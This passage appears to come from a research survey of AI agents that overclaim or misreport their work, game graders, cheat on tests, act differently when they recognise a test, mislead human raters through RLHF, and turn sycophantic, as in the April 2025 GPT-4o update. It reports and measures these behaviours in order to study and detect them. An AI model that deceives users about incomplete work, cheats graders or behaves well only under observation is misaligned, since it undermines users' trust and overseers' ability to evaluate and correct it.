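In a second experiment, the researchers told six of the models either to use helper agents or to do all the work themselves. With helpers, the share of defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that helpers improve coverage but not honesty. Users would still be better off, because misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%.

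The benchmark used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge in two steps. It classified each of the 774 incomplete runs as admitting the gap, leaving it out or claiming a complete review, and it checked whether each report identified each planted defect. The 80.4% figure and the factor of 1.8 therefore depend on the judge, but the 67.9% figure does not. The judge had a list of the unopened files, which made its task much easier than grading medical advice. The researchers had it judge each run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

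Repetition doesn't rule out bias, though, because a biased judge can still be consistent. By this judge's verdicts, the three Claude models misled users in 73% of their incomplete runs, compared with 93.6% for the three GPT-5.6 models. A preference for models from the judge's own family could explain some of that gap, but it is much less likely to explain the high overall rate.

The figures also don't measure how often agents mislead users in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, and say that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

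### Reports from real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared 435 randomly sampled work reports with the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). One author labelled each report by hand and another checked the labels.

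The researchers separately collected 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged it. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69.3% of them, misreported observations in 13.3%, given a faulty technical explanation in 12.4%, and credited real work to the wrong place or version in 8.3%. A claim could fall into more than one group. Mistakes that users never notice may be of different kinds.

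Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the right copy never received the requested change. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version. A judge that looked only for passing tests and a confident summary would have approved both.

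Resolving such a claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

A judge that reads the records as well as the report can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, and it found 59.7% of those the annotators had marked. A detector they built around the same model, with instructions based on their categories of error, found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. The same team devised the categories and labelled the test reports, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model the team's own definitions.

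Agents also overstate what they have done on larger projects. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that asks coding agents to build other agents to a customer's written requirements. The builder can test its work on a couple of example cases, and the researchers then test the finished agent on cases the builder never saw. When builders started from nothing and finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, their agents averaged 9.9 on the new cases. Both the builders and the agents they built claimed to have completed work that their own records showed they hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the new cases and was also one of the builders, but favoring its own work would have raised its scores, so this can't explain why they were so low.

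Agents doing research can overstate the result itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. That technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, yet their write-ups overstated the results. The percentages come from measuring the techniques, not from the write-ups. A shorter version with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) has the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Because the test used only one human technique for comparison, it can't show how often agents exaggerate their research.

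### Why agents might learn to overclaim

None of these studies establishes why agents misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, both starting from the fact that claiming to have read 240 proofs takes far less work than reading them. The first is that graders in training saw only the reports and rewarded convincing ones, so an agent that admitted a gap scored lower than one that hid it. The second is that the training tasks were easy enough for agents to do everything they reported. Training therefore never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appeared only when tasks became long. Neither explanation requires the agent to have beliefs about its grader, though some models do respond to such beliefs.

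Some evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

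## Policies that respond to what they think the grader wants

An agent that falsely reports having read 240 proofs may have a habit of writing confident reports. Another agent may write the same report because it expects its *grader* (the program, model or person that scores it) to reward confidence. The current grader gives both agents the same score, but changing the grader would affect them differently.

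Good behaviour raises the same problem. Suppose the health service's assistant gives the right paracetamol dose in every test. It may be working out which dose is safe for the child, or which dose the grader will mark as correct. The answers are identical as long as the grader marks the safe dose as correct. If a developer put the chance that the assistant was pursuing the grader's approval at 30% beforehand, a perfect score should leave that estimate unchanged, however many questions of this kind the test includes, because both explanations predict the score equally well.

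### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the earlier examples, policies mostly went wrong because the reward was wrong. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In a medical example, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

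Developers can correct the coin agent by moving the coin in some of the training levels. Running to the right then earns less reward than looking for the coin, so training favours policies that look for it.

This remedy may fail when the policy's goal is the grader's approval. Such a policy earns as much as one with the intended goal when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, and more when the grader rewards something else. Training therefore favours the intended goal only when the approval-seeking policy mispredicts what the grader will reward.

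*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can score highly, or even hack its reward, without seeking reward in this sense. For example, a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests may be following a narrow habit that involves no idea of a grader. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and those that want it for another reason, such as to avoid modification.

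Some models discuss their graders in their written reasoning. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model, a copy of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training (a *checkpoint*), reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4". Across tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader.

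Researchers can describe a grader in the prompt and see whether the model follows that grader's preferences, but capable models sometimes recognise this as a test. One model chose the user's preference over the described grader's because it expected the real graders to reward that choice, so its answer looked like loyalty to the user.

### Measuring the grader gap

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. Their method has four steps:

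1. Pick a choice with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code.
2. Have a language model write thousands of news articles, memos and textbooks set in a world where OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards double quotes and another authority wants single quotes.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
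4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses double quotes.

The documents cover only what the authorities want. They never describe how AI models respond, since a model might simply imitate the description. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the grader wants single quotes

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100. A model that ignores the documents and uses double quotes 70% of the time has a gap of 0.

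The team added the opposing authority because of a problem in early experiments, where the documents described only one authority. One model, which had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was then trained on documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would support the law. Similarly, a model whose goal is to serve users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. It can't easily assume this if the documents state that users want the opposite.

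The opposing authority was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The contrast doesn't rule out every innocent explanation, because OpenAI builds its own graders and a model might treat the grader as better evidence of what the company wants than its leaders' statements.

For most comparisons, the team converted the rates to log odds before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.4, and a rise from 50% to 59% as 0.36.

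### A growing gap during o3's training

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that was part of o3's development. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and a task about keeping a promise. The evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises and coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

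The small changes in the other pairs suggest that the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to authorities in general. They don't fully rule out that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge an existing preference for the grader but wouldn't create a preference between two authorities the model treated alike. Højmark and colleagues checked this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the growth.

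*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) found a similar trend in the model's written reasoning from the same run. On tests of whether the model would deceive or misbehave, the share of samples in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no training on tests of this kind.

### When honesty depends on the grader

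Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these demands. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its programming task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each rate based on about 300 attempts.

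| What the grader rewards in the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents. The documents that favoured task completion therefore changed little, and most of the gap comes from the drop to 9%. In the 9% condition, the model usually kept its promise against the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership, who wanted the task completed. A tester who saw only that result would probably have called the model honest.

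In a second test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run software tests and fail an honest answer, so it made a commitment and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such reasoning is.

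### Testing the measure on known cases

To check that the grader gap measures what it should, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents described a conflict between what the grader and users wanted.

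On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. This version did lean less towards the grader than the original model did. Changes in the gap therefore seem more trustworthy than its absolute size, which could also reflect documents that happen to make one authority more convincing.

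A more independent test used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their work. On one of the style choices, the average grader gap was 86 points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated, against 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points against 2. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned editing test files, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

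### The missing safety training

One published criticism is that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, which might teach a model to put its developer's wishes above a grader's. The original gpt-oss-120b partly answers this criticism, because OpenAI released it after safety training and it still had a 33-point gap. But that figure comes from one style choice on one set of short problems.

OpenAI compared the late o3 checkpoint with the released o3 model, which did have safety training. The table shows how often each model reasoned about oversight or grading and how often it misbehaved.

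| Test | Reasoning about oversight or grading, checkpoint | Same, released o3 | Misbehaviour, checkpoint | Same, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test of ability | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether safety training's apparent success in the log test meant that the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or that it had learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. Measuring the grader gap on the released model would help to distinguish the two, but the July study covered only the checkpoints.

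Critics also said it was strange to ask a model to believe that leadership had a policy on quotation marks. This objection matters less for the honesty result, since a company might well demand honesty.

The team also notes that the growth comes from a single training run and that most of the tasks were short. On some tasks, models often failed to recall the documents. The team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method failed. Future models may recognise the documents as fake, which would stop the method from working.

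### Cheating less when told about a test

Measuring the grader gap requires access to a model's training, but anyone who can prompt a model can run a simpler check by telling it that it is in a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) did this with a task built to tempt models into cheating, and added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

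| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line didn't forbid anything, yet it reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. It may have hinted at what the tester wanted, and a model that sincerely wanted to help would also have responded to such a hint. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, so the true difference between tested and untested behaviour could be larger than the table suggests.

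This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The post's original title described Fable 5.2 as "very, very paranoid", but peralice withdrew it after a reader's comment.

Anthropic's own figures also suggest that its models increasingly act on signs of a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit results.

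Anthropic didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three scenarios designed to provoke extreme behaviour such as blackmail. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and the company didn't trust its behaviour there to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

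### What a low cheating rate shows

In December 2026, news reports such as Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) said that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. The primary source is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's cheating test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries, as when an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

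OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from SpaceX's AI division. If every scenario ran five times, each model had 125 runs, and 0.8% is a single run. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so the order of the models with the lowest rates means little. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

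These figures compare companies, so they don't show that cheating has fallen over time. In June 2026, the AI testing organisation METR detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on one of its standard set-ups. METR and Gray Swan used different tests, so their results can't be combined into a trend.

The same model can also have very different rates on different tests. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's cases and in 34% of peralice's runs without the added line. A measured rate depends on how often the model recognises a test and how often the tester detects cheating:

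visible cheating = share detected × (s × rate in recognised tests + (1 − s) × rate in unrecognised tests)

Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and testers detect every case. If it recognises 10% of tests, testers will see it cheat about 31% of the time. If a later version recognises 90%, they will see it cheat only about 10% of the time, even though it would still cheat 34% of the time in ordinary work that it didn't mistake for a test.

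Detection can fail too. On peralice's own larger benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of Fable 5.2's cases, the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described, which materially changed what its solutions did. The descriptions seemed reasonable, so peralice at first thought these cases were grader errors and found the discrepancy only on a closer look. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

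The amount of cheating that auditors find varies widely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had auditors check 1,518 attempts by 22 models at computer-security problems. With ordinary prompts, the models passed 41.5% of the problems on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. An earlier government audit of logs from the same benchmark found cheating in only 0.3% of them. When the prompts forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more than they had with ordinary prompts.

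The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably disclose it. Testers therefore can't count on models to report the cheating that testers miss.

A real fall in cheating during tests is still useful because it makes the test scores better evidence of ability and shows that the model can do without the shortcuts when something in the situation discourages them. It doesn't show what discourages them. If a developer penalises cheating in training, the visible rate should fall whether the model aims to do the task properly or to win the grader's approval. To distinguish these cases, testers have to vary what the model believes about its grader, or measure results in ordinary use that no grader scored in training.

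## Human approval as the measure of success

The scores discussed so far come mostly from models and programs. People could provide the scores instead, but they can rate only what they see, understand and have time to check. If the health service had patients rate the assistant's answers and treated a high average as success, a policy trained on those ratings could learn to exploit those limits.

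### What the rater can't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what an agent did. The rater estimates the reward by averaging over what might have happened, weighting each possibility by how likely they believe it is. They then compare pieces of work as in the Bradley–Terry model, using these estimates instead of the true rewards. Given unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater on average.

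In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second software package, and the rater sees only the log. The driver is worth 1 point. The second package adds 10 points if the installation works, which happens half the time, and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts 1 more point. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

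A hidden failure has a true total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, and never trying has a total of 1. The rater therefore gives a silent log the average, −2, while an openly logged failure gets −4. Hiding the failure raises the rating by 2 points but lowers the true total by 1.

| Policy | Average rating | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Try the second package and log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second package and hide any failure | 4.5 | 3.0 |
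| Install only the driver | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes the rater overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and it gets a higher rating than the best policy. The definition doesn't require intent. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explains that learning by trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour. He compares it to a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the debris under the couch.

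In this example, a more suspicious rater would give honest logging the higher rating if they thought the probability that a silent log hides a failure was above 5/6. But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to install only the driver, for a true reward of 1, but the rater scores it −4.4. Trying the second package and logging the result scores −2.5, which is also its true reward. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that usually fails, because the logged result shows the rater that the agent is hiding nothing.

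This is *overjustification*, in which the agent makes its work worse in order to reduce how much the rater underestimates it. The agent can also do this by showing off a success. In another example, a program installs silently when all goes well, but the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success. Printing a long log that the user doesn't want raises the agent's rating from 0.75 to 2.5 but lowers the true reward from 3.0 to 2.5. Emmons compares this to a child who keeps carrying the broom past parents who are trying to watch television.

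These two failures cover every case in the model where the top-rated policy is not the best one, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The reason is simple arithmetic:

average rating = true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy has a higher rating than the best policy but a lower true reward, either the overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk, which is overjustification.

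Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm the rater's exact beliefs, so it could account for what the rater couldn't see. In four small simulations, this produced the best policy three times, though they attributed one of these successes to luck, and ordinary training never produced it. In the remaining case, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could show how the rater valued each outcome. Outside a simulation, a developer wouldn't know the rater's exact beliefs, which also differ from person to person.

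A user who reads only a coding agent's final report is in much the same position as the rater with the log. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) asked ten volunteers to judge, from text alone, whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do its work. The majority vote recognised none of the 15 responses that had complied. Agreement between raters was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study made the task deliberately hard, so the figures don't show how often people make this mistake in ordinary use.

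### What the rater has no time to check

Raters can also make mistakes when they have all the information they need. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small open models of about 7 billion parameters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward fitted to people's preferences.

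One model answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write and run their own tests. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers, and the ten for the programming task were students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

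The reading model trained on one of two learned rewards. The task-specific reward imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other came from general votes on the Chatbot Arena website. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They then compared evaluators' judgements of each model before and after training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

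| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

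The evaluators tried just as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result isn't explained by a few people who were easily fooled.

The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their own tests. In one case, its wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators could see the error easily.

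The programming reward made this outcome more likely because models earned it by passing two easy tests. But it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

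These were weak models by current standards, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. In a shopping test in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. On political questions the increases were smaller, between about 4% and 10%. The figures for misleading language don't measure how many people it misled.

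### What time, tools and expertise add

Wen and colleagues' experiment is also evidence for human judgement. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. People therefore supplied both the mistaken verdicts and the answers used to identify them as mistaken, and an important difference between the two groups was time.

For some goals, a person's verdict is the best measure of success. If the health service wants worried parents to find an answer clear and kind, the parents' opinion is very close to the true reward. A program that checks doses can't measure that opinion, and a judge model can only predict it.

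Expertise helps in judging harder material. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied how often leading models reach the right answer to a science question by an improper shortcut. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without knowing how an automatic auditor had classified them. Adjusting the auditor's figures to match the experts' labels raised the estimated rate of shortcuts for the three strongest models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. A developer relying on the auditor alone would have thought the models' reasoning sounder than the experts did.

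Tools can help by showing raters more of what happened. In Lang and colleagues' model, unlimited comparisons by a rater who sees everything are enough to determine the true reward of each piece of work up to a constant. A tool that displayed the suppressed error messages would remove the agent's reason to suppress them. Because full inspection takes a lot of work, Lang and colleagues mention combining a few fully inspected ratings with many that take less work.

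Raters may not use a tool well even when they have access to it, as the programmers' own tests showed. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but not much better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

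As with reward models, it matters where raters' remaining errors are. One participant in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that in some situations human ratings are very far from what people want, so optimising them goes badly wrong. The other replies that training on ratings rewards a mixture of looking good and being good, so it should preserve some of the real goal. Wen and colleagues' results fit the first view better, since approval rose while correctness hardly changed. But looking right was much easier than being right in their tasks, and the second view is more plausible where checking is easy.

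### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval failed as a measure of success in a well-known case in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

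The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites other research that suggests the same cause for increases in sycophancy after RLHF.

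Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including on the tests of behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

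Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It relied on the favourable numbers over the experts' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

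OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception, unreliability or a poor personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

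Only OpenAI has the data behind this account, and because the company changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode is clearer evidence about testing than about training. Two groups judged the same model before launch, and the smaller group, which had studied how the model was supposed to behave, noticed something that did not show up in the users' aggregate ratings.

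### Approval before and after the consequences

Users in an A/B test say whether they like an answer before they know its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes by training two copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as shopping assistants. They trained one on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution.

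Without the simulation, a rater has to predict whether a purchase will work out, relying partly on what the assistant said, so the assistant can raise its rating by exaggerating. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating doesn't raise the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

In training, a larger language model simulated the customer, the rater and the world, but the test used 200 real people. Each had a requirement, questioned one of the assistants about three products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and Liang and colleagues counted returns as regret. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and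 up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on the price.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two assistants, although customers of the first would have done better on average by buying nothing. For the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, customers who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no significant relationship for the other assistant. Ratings that are informative about one policy can therefore be nearly useless for another that was trained on ratings of the same kind.

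The setting suited later judgement unusually well because customers learned the relevant fact within minutes and couldn't mistake it. Real users may never learn such a fact. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model flagged conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

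The ratings were very different when a conversation showed that the harm had already happened. Regret lowered them only when users realised that something had gone wrong. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

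The data don't prove that users prefer harmful answers, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies neither reduced the rate of disempowering replies nor raised it much. Some learned rewards may therefore fail to discourage the behaviour, even if they don't strongly encourage it.

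Later judgement has errors too. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* recalls a theme park visit where queues took up 95% of the time but make up about 30% of their memory of it. A visitor's rating at the park and a rating a month later would measure different things, and it isn't obvious which one the park should try to raise.

The health service has less of a dilemma, because it cares whether the child received the right dose. It could ask parents to rate the assistant a week later, when they know whether the fever went down. But most fevers go down anyway, so a parent who gave too little paracetamol might still be grateful for the advice. The service would need a record of the dose to find that error.

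## Correcting a judge with a few trusted labels

A dose record, or a pharmacist's verdict on an answer, costs far more than a grade from a judge model. Suppose the health service can afford 200 pharmacist verdicts on its assistant's answers, while a judge can grade 10,000. The pass rate from the judge may be badly wrong, and 200 verdicts give only a rough estimate. Statisticians combine the two by using the verdicts to measure the judge's errors and correct its pass rate.

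### Working back from the error rates

A judge's *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes. If a share θ of the answers are right, then:

judge's pass rate = true-positive rate × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

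θ = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If it passes 60% of all answers, the share that are actually correct is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. This judge's raw score is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. The raw score also understates progress, because an improvement from 50% to 60% in the true share raises the pass rate only from 60% to 66%.

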